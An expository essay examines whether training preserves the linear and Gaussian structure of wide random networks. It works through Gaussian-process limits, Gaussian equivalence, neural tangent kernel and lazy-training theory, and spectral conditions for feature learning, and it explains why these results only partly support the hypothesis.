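# Does stochastic gradient descent preserve the linear and Gaussian structure of a neural network's initial representations?

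## What the hypothesis claims and what an untrained network looks like

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, which gives one number per unit (the unit's pre-activation), and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and together they form its representation of the input. A layer's width is its number of units. At initialisation, before any training, the weights are random numbers, usually drawn from a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Training then changes the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures the network's errors.

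Researchers who examine trained networks often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. In some image generators, moving a face's representation along one such direction puts sunglasses on the face. A direction is called a linear concept direction if one can read or change the presence or strength of a concept along it. Nobody designs networks to store concepts this way, so the pattern needs explaining. One proposed explanation, the preservation hypothesis, is that a wide random network already has representations that are close to linear and Gaussian before training, and that training stops so near the starting point that these properties survive.

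### Millidge's suggestion and its three claims

AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed the hypothesis in *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, published in April 2023. Millidge called the argument "pretty speculative" and based it on circumstantial evidence. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers fit to activations, recover a fair amount of information. Erasing a linear subspace can often remove a concept from a model, and adding together the weights of different models can produce a working model.

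The post then lists six possible reasons. Natural abstractions might themselves be linear and compositional. The training algorithm might favour simple solutions, including linear ones. Linear codes might generalise better, and they might also compress better. Engineers might have settled on nearly linear nonlinearities such as ReLU because strongly nonlinear functions are hard to train. The sixth reason is a warning that human observers might notice only the linear features and miss everything else.

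The preservation hypothesis is the fifth, and it is two sentences long. Larger networks move less from their initial state during training, so a first-order Taylor expansion around that state approximates them better. If the initialisation makes the default representations linear and Gaussian, training may find a solution close enough to the initial state to keep most of that structure. Millidge called this "NTK-like", after the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products between the output's gradients at pairs of inputs.

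It did not fare well in the comments. One reader pointed to work in which the kernels of realistic networks kept changing throughout training, and in which no kernel taken from the start or the middle of training reproduced how the networks improve with scale. Millidge agreed, and called the explanation "bad in its specifics", though still useful at a coarse level. He also put a number, which he described as completely uncalibrated, on his broader view: networks are probably "90% linear" in their feature representations. The hypothesis is thus a conjecture that its own author has half withdrawn. It still repays study, because it breaks into three claims that researchers can test and that can fail separately:

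- The initial-structure claim: an untrained network's representations are linear and Gaussian.
- The nearness claim: training ends close to initialisation.
- The inheritance claim: because training ends close by, the initial structure survives, and the surviving structure explains the linear concept directions of trained networks.

A network could start out linear and Gaussian, and training could then move it far from that starting point. Its weights could stay close to their initial values while its representations changed a great deal. Or it could keep its initial structure, but that structure could be the wrong kind to explain concept directions. The mathematics of untrained networks bears most directly on this last possibility.

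How far a network moves from its initial state depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss over the whole training set and moves every weight a small step against it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a gradient estimated from a small random batch of examples. Adam, long the usual choice for language models, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size, so weights with small gradients move about as much as weights with large ones. Muon, a newer method for weight matrices, averages the gradient matrix over steps and makes the singular values of the result roughly equal, so the update acts with similar strength in every direction it contains.

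Millidge used "SGD" to mean the whole family of optimisers, but results for one optimiser need not carry over to another. For example, *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) proved that the first gradient-descent step on the first layer of a two-layer network is approximately a rank-one matrix, so nearly all of the change lies along a single direction. Muon would enlarge the small changes in the other directions towards the size of the main one.

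### Three meanings of "linear"

A function is linear in its input if scaling the input scales the output by the same factor and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs. A network is linear in its parameters if its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights around initialisation approximates its output well. A network encodes a concept linearly if a direction in activation space represents that concept.

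None of these implies the others. A commenter on Millidge's post gave the function a·sin(x) + b·cos(y), which is linear in the parameters a and b but nonlinear in the inputs x and y. Conversely, a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, w₂·w₁·x, is linear in x but nonlinear in its parameters, because the two weights multiply each other.

As an example of concept encoding, take two bits a and b and the concept "exactly one of them is 1". No linear function of a and b computes this concept, so it has no direction in the input. A hidden layer with the two units ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1) gives it a direction, because the first activation minus twice the second equals 1 when exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise.

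The ambiguity confused the commenters. One suggested checking on real images whether f(kx) equals k·f(x). Millidge answered that the map from input to output is clearly nonlinear and that he meant linearity in a latent space. In his account, one nonlinear function encodes the input as a vector z, a second decodes z into the output, and adding or rescaling vectors in the latent space produces the matching change in meaning.

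So the hypothesis has to explain concept encoding. Linearity in the parameters is part of the nearness claim, since a network whose parameters move little stays in the range where its Taylor expansion is accurate. Linearity in the input is the most natural reading of "the default representations are linear", and theorists have worked it out in detail for random layers. The hypothesis needs an argument connecting linearity in the input to concept encoding, and Millidge's post does not give one.

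### Four meanings of "Gaussian"

The other adjective is looser still. It can refer to any of the following:

- Gaussian weights: a histogram of the entries of a weight matrix follows a bell curve.
- Gaussian over draws: for one fixed input, a unit's pre-activation follows a bell curve as someone redraws the random weights again and again.
- Gaussian over inputs: for one fixed set of weights, a layer's activations follow a bell curve as the input varies.
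- Gaussian equivalence: in certain high-dimensional limits, nonlinear random features behave like a linear map of the input plus independent Gaussian noise.

The hypothesis requires activations to be Gaussian over inputs, because training produces one network and researchers look for concept directions by running many inputs through it. The initial weights are Gaussian by construction, which is useful mainly because a change in the shape of their histogram shows that training moved them. Gaussianity over random draws of the weights describes a population of untrained networks, but Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the theory of wide random networks deals almost exclusively with this property. Gaussian equivalence combines linearity and Gaussianity in a single statement, so it is the most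 exact form of the claim about initial structure.

### Why a wide random layer is Gaussian

In a network with one hidden layer of n units, the pre-activation of an output unit for a fixed input is a sum, z = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ, where aⱼ is the activation of hidden unit j and wⱼ is the weight that connects it to the output. The usual initialisation draws each wⱼ independently with mean zero and variance σ²/n, so that the variance of the sum does not grow with the width. Each hidden unit has its own independent incoming weights, so the n products wⱼaⱼ are independent, identically distributed and each small. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of z approaches a Gaussian as n grows, with variance σ² times the average of aⱼ².

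Pre-activations can be Gaussian even if the weights are not. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) explains that, for bounded activation functions, the output weights only need to be independent and share a finite variance proportional to 1/n. Bell-shaped pre-activations are therefore weak evidence about the distribution of the weights.

With Gaussian weights, we can also calculate how quickly z approaches the limit. Given the hidden activations, z is exactly Gaussian at any width, and only its variance, (σ²/n)(a₁² + … + aₙ²), changes from draw to draw. For ReLU units without bias terms, the kurtosis of z is therefore 3 + 15/n, where kurtosis is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance and equals 3 for a Gaussian. The kurtosis is 4.5 at width 10 and 3.06 at width 256, and at width 4,096 it is almost impossible to distinguish from 3 by measurement.

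Neal (1994) applied this reasoning to whole functions. The outputs of the same random network on two inputs are jointly Gaussian in the limit, and the same holds for any finite list of inputs. A random function with that property is a Gaussian process, which is completely described by its mean and its covariance function, or kernel. In *Priors for Infinite Networks* (1996), Neal noted that the result changes for weights drawn from non-Gaussian stable distributions, whose tails are too heavy for a finite variance.

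Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the limit to deep networks by induction. They let the first layer become infinitely wide, then the second, and so on. If the pre-activations of one layer are independent Gaussian processes, the activations computed from them are independent too, and the central limit theorem applies again at the next layer. The kernel follows a recursion:

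K_l(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² · E[φ(u)φ(v)]

Here φ is the nonlinearity, σ_b² and σ_w² set the variances of the biases and weights, and u and v are Gaussian variables whose covariances come from the previous layer's kernel. The first layer's kernel depends only on the inner product of the two inputs, so the distribution of a wide random network's outputs depends only on the lengths of the input vectors and the angles between them.

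Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, removed the artificial order of limits by letting all hidden layers widen together. Their proof holds for any nonlinearity that grows at most linearly, which includes ReLU. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) covers architectures that use the same weights in several places, as convolutional networks do. The initial-structure claim is therefore well supported, at least over random draws of the weights. But Matthews and colleagues also remark that Gaussian-process behaviour implies the lack of a hierarchical representation, which they give as a reason one might want to avoid it. This is awkward for the inheritance claim because, if trained networks build complex features out of simple ones, they could not have inherited that hierarchy from a wide random network.

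### From redrawn weights to varying inputs

A unit's values can be Gaussian over draws of the weights without being Gaussian over inputs. On a data set of two inputs, each unit of a fixed network takes only two values, whatever the network's width, so its distribution over inputs is not Gaussian. Yet the randomness of the weights alone makes the unit's value on each input Gaussian over draws. Gaussianity over inputs requires suitable inputs as well as random weights.

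Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center study the version that the hypothesis depends on, in which the weights of a random network are held fixed and the inputs are Gaussian. They calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, using its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order cumulants are the covariances, and all higher orders are zero for a Gaussian. Keeping only the first two orders therefore amounts to treating every layer as jointly Gaussian. With that approximation, the mean squared error of the calculated average output shrinks in proportion to 1/n², where n is the network's width, and including each further order reduces the error by another factor of n. The proofs cover polynomial activation functions. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers and widths up to 256, the errors followed the predicted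 curves once the networks were wide enough.

So a fixed random network is close to Gaussian over Gaussian inputs, and gets closer as its width grows. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, so a deeper network needs more width to stay equally Gaussian. This result does not carry over directly to photographs or text, which fall into clusters. For example, if half of the inputs share a large component, a unit that responds to it will have a distribution of activations with two peaks.

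The guarantees also hold only before training. For partly trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured component, which training has selected for low loss, and a random component. Under the preservation hypothesis, the random component would still shape most of what a researcher finds inside the network.

### Gaussian equivalence and the ReLU calculation

The ReLU function can be written as ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the average of a linear function and an absolute value. If the pre-activation z is standard normal, the activation's mean is E|z|/2 = 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The coefficient of its linear part is the average of z·ReLU(z), which is 0.5. The residual, |z|/2 − 0.399, has mean zero, no correlation with z, and a standard deviation of √(1/2 − 1/4 − 1/(2π)), about 0.30. The activation's variance is 0.341, of which the linear part contributes 0.25.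 A linear function of the pre-activation, and hence of the layer's input, therefore accounts for about 73% of a ReLU unit's variance.

The remaining 27% depends only on z, so it is not random. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) lists the coefficients of ReLU's expansion in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another when their input is Gaussian. The first two coefficients are the same 0.399 and 0.5, and the third, for the quadratic term, works out to 0.282. The quadratic term therefore accounts for another 23% of the variance, and all higher terms together account for just over 3%.

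In high dimensions, the residual can nevertheless resemble independent noise, because it is almost uncorrelated between units. For two units with random weights on a d-dimensional input, the correlation ρ between their pre-activations is typically around 1/√d. The linear parts of their activations then have a covariance of about 0.25ρ, while their residuals have a covariance of only about 0.08ρ². For d = 200, these are roughly 0.018 and 0.0004.

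Hu and Lu (2020) proved a precise version of this intuition in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*. They freeze a random first layer and train only a linear readout. Then they replace each activation with the sum of its mean, its linear part and independent Gaussian noise of matching size. In the proportional limit, where the number of training examples, the number of units and the input dimension all go to infinity at fixed ratios, the original model and the replacement have the same training and test errors. The proof requires Gaussian inputs and an odd activation function such as tanh, which rules out ReLU. However, the two models also gave nearly identical errors in a simulation with ReLU, 200 input dimensions and 600 examples. For squared error with a ridge penalty (a cost on large readout weights), Mei and Montanari (2019) had proved a matching result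 that includes ReLU in *The generalization error of random features regression*. The inputs do not always have to be Gaussian. *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020) establishes a similar equivalence for inputs from single-layer generative models, and supports it by experiment for deep ones.

These theorems equate errors and do not imply that the activations are Gaussian. Mei and Montanari call the random features "highly non-Gaussian". For example, a ReLU unit with a standard normal pre-activation outputs exactly zero for half of all inputs, whatever the network's width.

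The limit is also restrictive. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) let the numbers of units and examples grow with the square of the input dimension. In that setting, if the target depends on only a few directions in the input, the equivalence gives wrong predictions whenever the training loss or the test loss is not squared error. With that much data, the readout can learn a quadratic function of a single direction, and the square of a Gaussian variable is not Gaussian. Wen and colleagues correct the theory by adding a small number of non-Gaussian components to the Gaussian model. Large modern networks train on far more examples than they have input dimensions, so they lie outside the regime in which "linear plus Gaussian noise" is exact.

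Depth weakens the linear part further. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, tracked the conjugate kernel, the matrix of inner products between the representations of different inputs, through the layers of a random network. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's contribution by a constant, the square of the linear coefficient of the centred and rescaled activation function. Their theorem assumes a smooth activation, but for ReLU the constant would be the same 0.73. About 21% of the input's contribution would remain after five layers, and less than 5% after ten. Their network has no skip connections, which carry the input forward in a transformer and would slow the decline.

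### Why linearity in the input does not give concept directions

If the initial-structure claim held perfectly, a random layer would be a linear map plus noise, and a linear readout from it could compute only noisy linear functions of the input. Ba and colleagues state that, in the proportional limit, ridge regression on a random layer cannot beat the best linear model on the raw input, so its error is at least the size of the target's nonlinear part. For example, the concept "the first coordinate is far from zero, in either direction" can be represented by x₁² − 1. This target has no linear part, so the readout does no better than a constant guess.

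Any concept with a direction in such a layer therefore also had a direction in the input. For example, the overall brightness of an image is linear in its pixels, and a random layer will preserve it. Whether a face is wearing sunglasses is not a linear function of pixels in any useful sense, because the face can be anywhere in the frame and under any light. Most of the concepts whose directions prompted Millidge's post are similarly nonlinear in the input. The closer a random layer is to being linear in its input, the less the survival of that linearity through training could explain these directions.

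A wide enough random layer escapes the limitation. Mei and Montanari cite a result that random features can learn only linear functions until their number approaches the square of the input dimension, after which quadratic concepts start to become readable. But the information about those concepts comes from the 27% of the variance that the linear approximation treats as noise. Defending the inheritance claim would require showing that random nonlinear features already contain the concepts that trained networks encode, or that training adds those concepts without disturbing the rest of the representation.

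## The case that training stays near initialisation

Theorists have proved that gradient descent can fit the training data while barely changing any single weight, if the network is wide enough and its weights and learning rate are scaled in a certain way. Throughout training, the network then behaves like its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights.

### The linearised network and its kernel

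Let θ be the list of all weights, θ₀ their initial values, and f(x; θ) the network's output on input x, taken to be a single number. The first-order expansion is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in θ but usually not in x, because the gradient can depend on x in a complicated way. A linearised network is therefore a linear model on a fixed list of nonlinear features, one per weight, and the random initialisation determines those features.

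To see where the NTK comes from, suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors over the training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and that gradient descent takes very small steps with learning rate η. The weights move at the rate

dθ/dt = −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)

By the chain rule, the output on any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Θ is the NTK. An error on the training example xᵢ changes the output on x in proportion to Θ(x, xᵢ), so the kernel determines how the network generalises from one input to another. The equation holds for any differentiable network, but it is usually hard to solve because the gradients, and therefore the kernel, change as the weights move.

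If the kernel stays constant, the solution is simple. A pattern of errors that is an eigenvector of the kernel matrix, with eigenvalue λ, shrinks by the factor e^(−ηλt) independently of all other patterns. Once the errors have vanished, the prediction is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

where X and Y are the training inputs and targets and f₀ is the untrained network. This is a form of kernel regression, and one can compute it from the untrained network without running gradient descent at all.

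### When the kernel stays constant

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinite width. They draw every weight from a standard normal distribution and divide each layer's weighted sum by the square root of the number of units feeding into it. As the hidden layers widen, the initial kernel converges to a non-random function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. In this limit, the kernel doesn't change over any fixed training time, provided that the nonlinearity is smooth and the total training signal stays bounded. Squared error meets the second condition because the errors only shrink.

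Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, quantify how closely a wide network follows its linearisation. Their theorem covers full-batch gradient descent on squared error, for a network whose hidden layers all have width m. It requires the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix, λ_min, to be positive, and the learning rate to be below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. With probability close to 1, the gap between the network's output and that of its linearisation and the change in the kernel then both stay of order 1/√m throughout training. The weight vector moves a distance that does not grow with m, although its initial length does.

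In the ordinary parameterisation, where the small factors are part of the initial weights, the equivalent learning rate is smaller by a factor of the width. An engineer who doubles the width therefore has to halve the learning rate to keep meeting the theorem's learning-rate condition.

Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. As the width m increased, the relative change in the input and output weights fell as 1/√m, and the relative change in the weights between hidden layers fell as 1/m. The linearisation also tracked a convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. However, the approximation error grows with the size of the data set, so larger data sets need wider networks. The experiments also used learning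 rates small enough for training to follow the continuous-time equations closely. These results show that realistic architectures can train this way, but not that they normally do.

### A worked example

A network with one hidden layer of m units shows how the output can change while the units barely do. Let

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x)

where each aⱼ is fixed at +1 or −1 at random, each weight vector wⱼ has standard normal entries, and x has length 1. Every pre-activation zⱼ = wⱼ · x is then a standard normal number. Suppose the output on x is too low by 1, and gradient descent takes one step on this example with η = 1.

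- The gradient with respect to wⱼ is aⱼx/√m if the unit is active and zero otherwise, so each active unit's weight vector moves by 1/√m.
- Each active unit's pre-activation changes by aⱼ/√m.
- The output changes by the sum of (aⱼ/√m) · (aⱼ/√m) over the active units. Since aⱼ² = 1 and about half the units are active, this is about (m/2) · (1/m) = 1/2.

With 10,000 units, each active pre-activation has a typical size of 1 and shifts by only 0.01, yet the output rises by 0.5. The shifts add up because the gradient gives each one the sign that raises the output. Shifts of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel and move the output by only about 0.007.

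The linear approximation is accurate for the same reason. A ReLU unit departs from the approximation only if its pre-activation crosses zero, and fewer than 1% of the units start within 0.01 of zero. For smooth nonlinearities, *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a similar network the gradient keeps its size as the width m grows, while the matrix of second derivatives shrinks roughly as 1/√m.

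In this limit, the hidden layer's Gaussian distribution survives training. Each unit's pre-activation on each input ends up within order 1/√m of its starting value, so a histogram of that unit over a data set converges to the histogram it had before training. This holds for any initial shape, so if clustered inputs gave the histogram two peaks at initialisation, it will still have two peaks after training.

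Lee and colleagues proved that the outputs of infinitely wide networks stay Gaussian over draws of the initial weights throughout training. In *Wide stochastic networks*, Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2021) studied networks with one hidden layer that redraw their weights for every input. As the width grows, the output on a fixed input becomes Gaussian, and it remains so during training if the means and standard deviations of the weights stay within a fixed distance of their initial values. The preservation hypothesis also infers Gaussianity from closeness to initialisation, but it concerns variation over inputs rather than randomness in the weights.

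One direction in the hidden layer is an exception. The output f(x) is the projection of the activation vector onto the unit vector with entries aⱼ/√m, and training changes this projection by an amount of order 1, which is also its size before training. So even here, the network encodes what it learns along a direction in activation space, while each unit barely changes.

### Output scale decides, not width alone

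Millidge's argument starts from the premise that larger networks move less. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that this effect depends on how the output is scaled. They multiplied a model's output by a constant α, divided the loss by α², and assumed that the initial output is zero. Over a fixed training time, the weights then move by order 1/α and the output stays within order 1/α of the linearised model's output. If the output is multiplied by 1,000, the weights need to move only a thousandth as far to produce the same change in output, and the gradients hardly change over so short a distance. They called this lazy training, and it can happen in almost any differentiable model, including small ones.

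For squared error they give a sufficient condition. Training is lazy if

κ = (distance from initial output to target) × (size of second derivative) / (size of first derivative)²

is much less than 1. In a wide two-layer network whose output is a sum over m units multiplied by a factor s, κ is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(ms). With s = 1/√m, as in the worked example, both terms vanish as the network widens. With s = 1/m, the second term stays at 1 for every width. The example shows why. If the output is an average over the units, it can change by 1 only if typical pre-activations also change by about 1, however many units there are. The network can then be infinitely wide and still learn new features, in what theorists call the mean-field limit.

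Narrow networks can also stay near their initialisation during training if their initial weights are large. Chizat and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units to imitate one with three hidden units, on 100-dimensional inputs. As they increased the scale of the initial weights, test error rose, then levelled off at the linearised model's error.

They then tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10. As α rose from 1 to 10 million, the accuracy of a standard convolutional network called VGG-11 fell and then flattened out. Widened versions gave these results:

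| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |

Some of this gap comes from optimisation. The linearised networks did not fit their training data, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned kernel. They also cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%. Still, they concluded that the networks that perform well are far from the lazy limit. This is consistent with the close agreement that Lee and colleagues found, because a network can be lazy under one choice of scale and learning rate and perform better under another. Whether the preservation hypothesis holds therefore depends on how engineers set the output scale and learning rate as they enlarged the network, as well as on its size.

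### Extending the theory to classification

Until recently the theory also excluded cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. If the target puts all its probability on one class, the loss approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit, so the weights never settle near their starting point and the kernel diverges.

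In May 2026, Plenk and colleagues proved that wide networks trained with cross-entropy stay close to their linearisation if the trainer either adds a penalty proportional to the squared distance of the weights from their initial values or smooths the labels so that every class has some probability. In both cases the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√m and stays small throughout training.

They also trained four-layer networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. With ordinary labels, the kernel diverged. With smoothed labels it converged, but only after moving noticeably. With a small penalty it stayed almost constant, even in fairly narrow networks.

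The extension is useful for theory but offers only limited support for the nearness claim, because its penalty pulls the weights back to where they started, which builds in most of what the hypothesis is meant to explain. Ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero instead. Language models usually train with cross-entropy against the single token that came next, and the unpenalised theory fails in that case. Real training runs stop after finitely many steps, so the divergence does not prove that such a model ends far from initialisation, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it ends nearby.

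### The weaker claim about early training

A more modest position is that only the beginning of training is nearly linear. In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2020), Hu, Xiao and colleagues proved that a two-layer network early in training makes almost the same predictions as a linear model of the input. This weaker result needs much less width.

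When only the first layer trains, the theorem requires the number of hidden units and the number of examples to be at least of order d^(1+ε), where d is the input dimension and ε is a small positive constant. The inputs must have roughly independent coordinates after a linear transformation, and the learning rate η must be well below d. The mean squared difference between the network and the linear model is then at most a negative power of d for a number of steps proportional to d·log(d)/η. That is enough steps for the linear model to come close to its optimum if the data vary substantially in every direction. When the second layer also trains, the linear model needs an extra feature that depends on the length of the input vector.

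As with Gaussian equivalence, the proof relies on correlations being small in high dimensions. Because the inner product of two inputs is small, the kernel depends on it almost linearly, and the higher-order terms are too small to affect the first phase of training.

Hu and colleagues checked this on synthetic data with 50 input dimensions and a network of width 256. For about the first 1,000 steps, the network's losses were indistinguishable from the linear model's. After that, the linear model stopped improving while the network kept improving. They found the same pattern when networks with four hidden layers learned to distinguish cats from horses in shrunken CIFAR-10 images. After about 1,000 steps, these networks began to reduce the part of the error that no linear function of the pixels could remove.

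This evidence is sound, but it covers the start of training, and the preservation hypothesis is about the end. It also suggests a problem for the hypothesis, because the network departs from the linear model when it begins to learn what a linear function of the input cannot express, which includes most of the concepts that interest researchers.

### Can a frozen kernel learn features?

If a network stayed in the lazy regime until the end of training, its predictions would come from kernel regression with features fixed at initialisation. Researchers often reuse a trained network by removing its last layer and fitting a new one for another task. In the lazy limit, the layers they kept would be almost the same as an untrained network's, so the earlier training would barely help with the new task.

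Yang and Hu (2021) illustrated this objection with word2vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. According to St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, the word vectors stayed random in the infinitely wide lazy network and their accuracy on analogy questions was close to zero, while a different scaling that let the vectors move gave clearly better accuracy.

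In November 2025, St-Arnaud and colleagues published a reply that takes up a remark by Jacot and colleagues that the change in each hidden unit vanishes with width while the collective change remains significant. Yang and Hu had analysed a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, whereas St-Arnaud and colleagues use at least two hidden layers with ReLU and define the features by the whole last hidden layer instead of by its separate units. They prove that, in this setting, the inner product between the representations of two inputs changes during training, even in the lazy regime.

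The experiment used part of the text8 corpus and measured how far the last hidden layer moved. At width 10,000, the activation vector moved by 4.9 on average, and the largest change in a single unit was 0.096. At width 30,000, the figures were 10.6 and 0.138. Under lazy theory, the total change should level off and the change per unit should fall by a factor of about 1.7. Both rose, so these measurements do not show networks approaching the lazy limit.

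The theorem is more relevant, but it concerns raw inner products. In the worked example with 10,000 units, the inner product of a representation with itself is about 5,000, and a training step changes it by an amount of order 1. The kernel therefore changes in raw terms but is frozen relative to its size. Lee and colleagues measured the relative change in the conjugate kernel directly and found that it shrank roughly as 1/m.

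Using two hidden layers does not make the initial word vectors reflect similarity in meaning either. Every word enters the network as its own coordinate, so all pairs of distinct words are equally unrelated. The second ReLU layer gives every pair the same correlation, which is 1/π, or about 0.32, by the formula that St-Arnaud and colleagues quote. "Cat" therefore starts out as close to "treaty" as to "kitten", and any difference between those pairs has to come from training.

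The reply therefore supports one part of the preservation hypothesis but weakens another. It makes it more plausible that a lazy network could contain useful concept directions, since many tiny changes can add up along a direction while each unit's distribution stays the same. But training would have created those directions, and the initial structure would survive only as a background to them.

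## The case that representations change even when weights barely move

The preservation hypothesis relies on the assumption that if the weights end near their starting values, the representations change little. Whether this follows depends on how we measure distance. In a wide network, a weight matrix can change by less than 2% on the most common measure while the layer's output for some inputs changes by as much as its original length.

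### A small change with a large effect

Suppose a weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and columns, and its entries are independent Gaussians with variance 1/4,096. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is about √(4,096²/4,096) = 64. Its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is about 2. It maps a typical unit vector to a vector of length about 1.

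Suppose training adds the rank-one matrix D = u vᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1. Both norms of D equal 1. The matrix has changed by 1/64, or 1.6%, in Frobenius norm. The cosine similarity between the old and new matrices, treated as lists of numbers, is 0.9999. A typical entry is about 0.016 in size and has moved by about 0.0002.

For the input v, however, the output changes from Wv to Wv + u. Wv and u both have a length of about 1, and they are almost perpendicular because W is random. The change is therefore about as large as the original output and turns it by about 45 degrees.

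The effect is this large because the input lines up with v. For any other input x, the output changes by u times v · x. For a random unit vector, v · x is typically about 1/64, so the output changes by only 1.6%. The large effect also requires D to be concentrated in one direction. If D were random noise with the same Frobenius norm, its spectral norm would be about 0.03, and the output for v would also change by only 1.6%.

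The update also creates a linear concept direction. The projection of the new output onto u is u · Wx + v · x. The Gaussian part of W is still there, but for a unit input it contributes only noise to the first term, with a typical size of 1/64. If the component of x along v is 0.1, the second term is more than six times as large as the noise, so the layer now encodes the presence of v along u. The concept need not be linear in the network's original input if earlier layers computed v nonlinearly.

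### Why gradients produce such updates

For a single training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix is the outer product of two vectors. One is h, the activation vector that enters the layer, and the other is g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A gradient step with learning rate η is therefore

ΔW = −η g hᵀ

This matrix has rank one and acts most strongly on inputs that point along h, which is exactly the direction of the example that caused the update.

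The update from a batch of examples is an average of such matrices, and its rank could be much higher. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, measured how much this weakens the effect. They computed single gradient steps on CIFAR-10 images for networks with hidden layers of width 300, and divided the squared Frobenius norm of each update by its squared spectral norm. This ratio, the stable rank, is 1 for a rank-one matrix and would be 300 for a matrix that stretches all directions equally. It stayed below 10 even for large batches, and the updates remained well aligned with the activation vectors in the batch. The results looked similar after training. These were small fully connected networks, so the measurement does not show how low the rank is in a large transformer.

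Yang and colleagues argue that the same reasoning covers Adam, which processes each entry of the gradient separately. Muon is different because it makes the update's singular values roughly equal. An update with 4,096 singular values of 1 has a Frobenius norm of 64, the same as W. With Muon, a change that matters for the representation can therefore also be large in Frobenius norm, so the weights would no longer appear almost unchanged.

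### The spectral condition and the maximal-update limit

Yang and colleagues say that a network learns features if two things hold as the width n grows. The activation vector has a length of order √n, so a typical activation is of order 1, and training changes this vector by an amount of the same order. They show that a network meets this requirement if, in every layer, the spectral norms of W and ΔW are both of order

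√(n_out / n_in)

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer. For a square hidden matrix, both norms then stay of order 1 at every width, as in the example with 4,096 units. If either norm grows faster than this, training blows up in wide networks. The derivation assumes that the batch size does not grow with the width and that updates do not cancel the initial weights or each other.

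The NTK scaling does not meet the condition. Its hidden-layer updates shrink in spectral norm as the network widens, whereas a scaling called maximal update keeps them constant. The predicted changes over training, relative to each quantity's initial size, are:

| Quantity | NTK scaling | Maximal-update scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden representation | falls as 1/√n | stays constant |
| Hidden weights, spectral norm | falls as 1/√n | stays constant |
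| Hidden weights, Frobenius norm | falls as 1/n | falls as 1/√n |

Yang and colleagues trained ReLU networks of widths from 16 to 4,096 to tell airplanes from cars in 200 CIFAR-10 images. The representations and spectral norms followed the predictions for both scalings. The relative change in Frobenius norm fell as width increased, even in the networks whose representations kept changing.

This weakens the premise of Millidge's argument. Larger networks move less by Frobenius norm under both scalings, so that observation cannot be used to tell which regime a network is in. The rate at which the movement shrinks with width is more informative. Lee and colleagues found that the relative change in the weights between hidden layers fell as 1/m, where m is the width, which matches the NTK column, whereas a fall as 1/√m would have been compatible with full feature learning.

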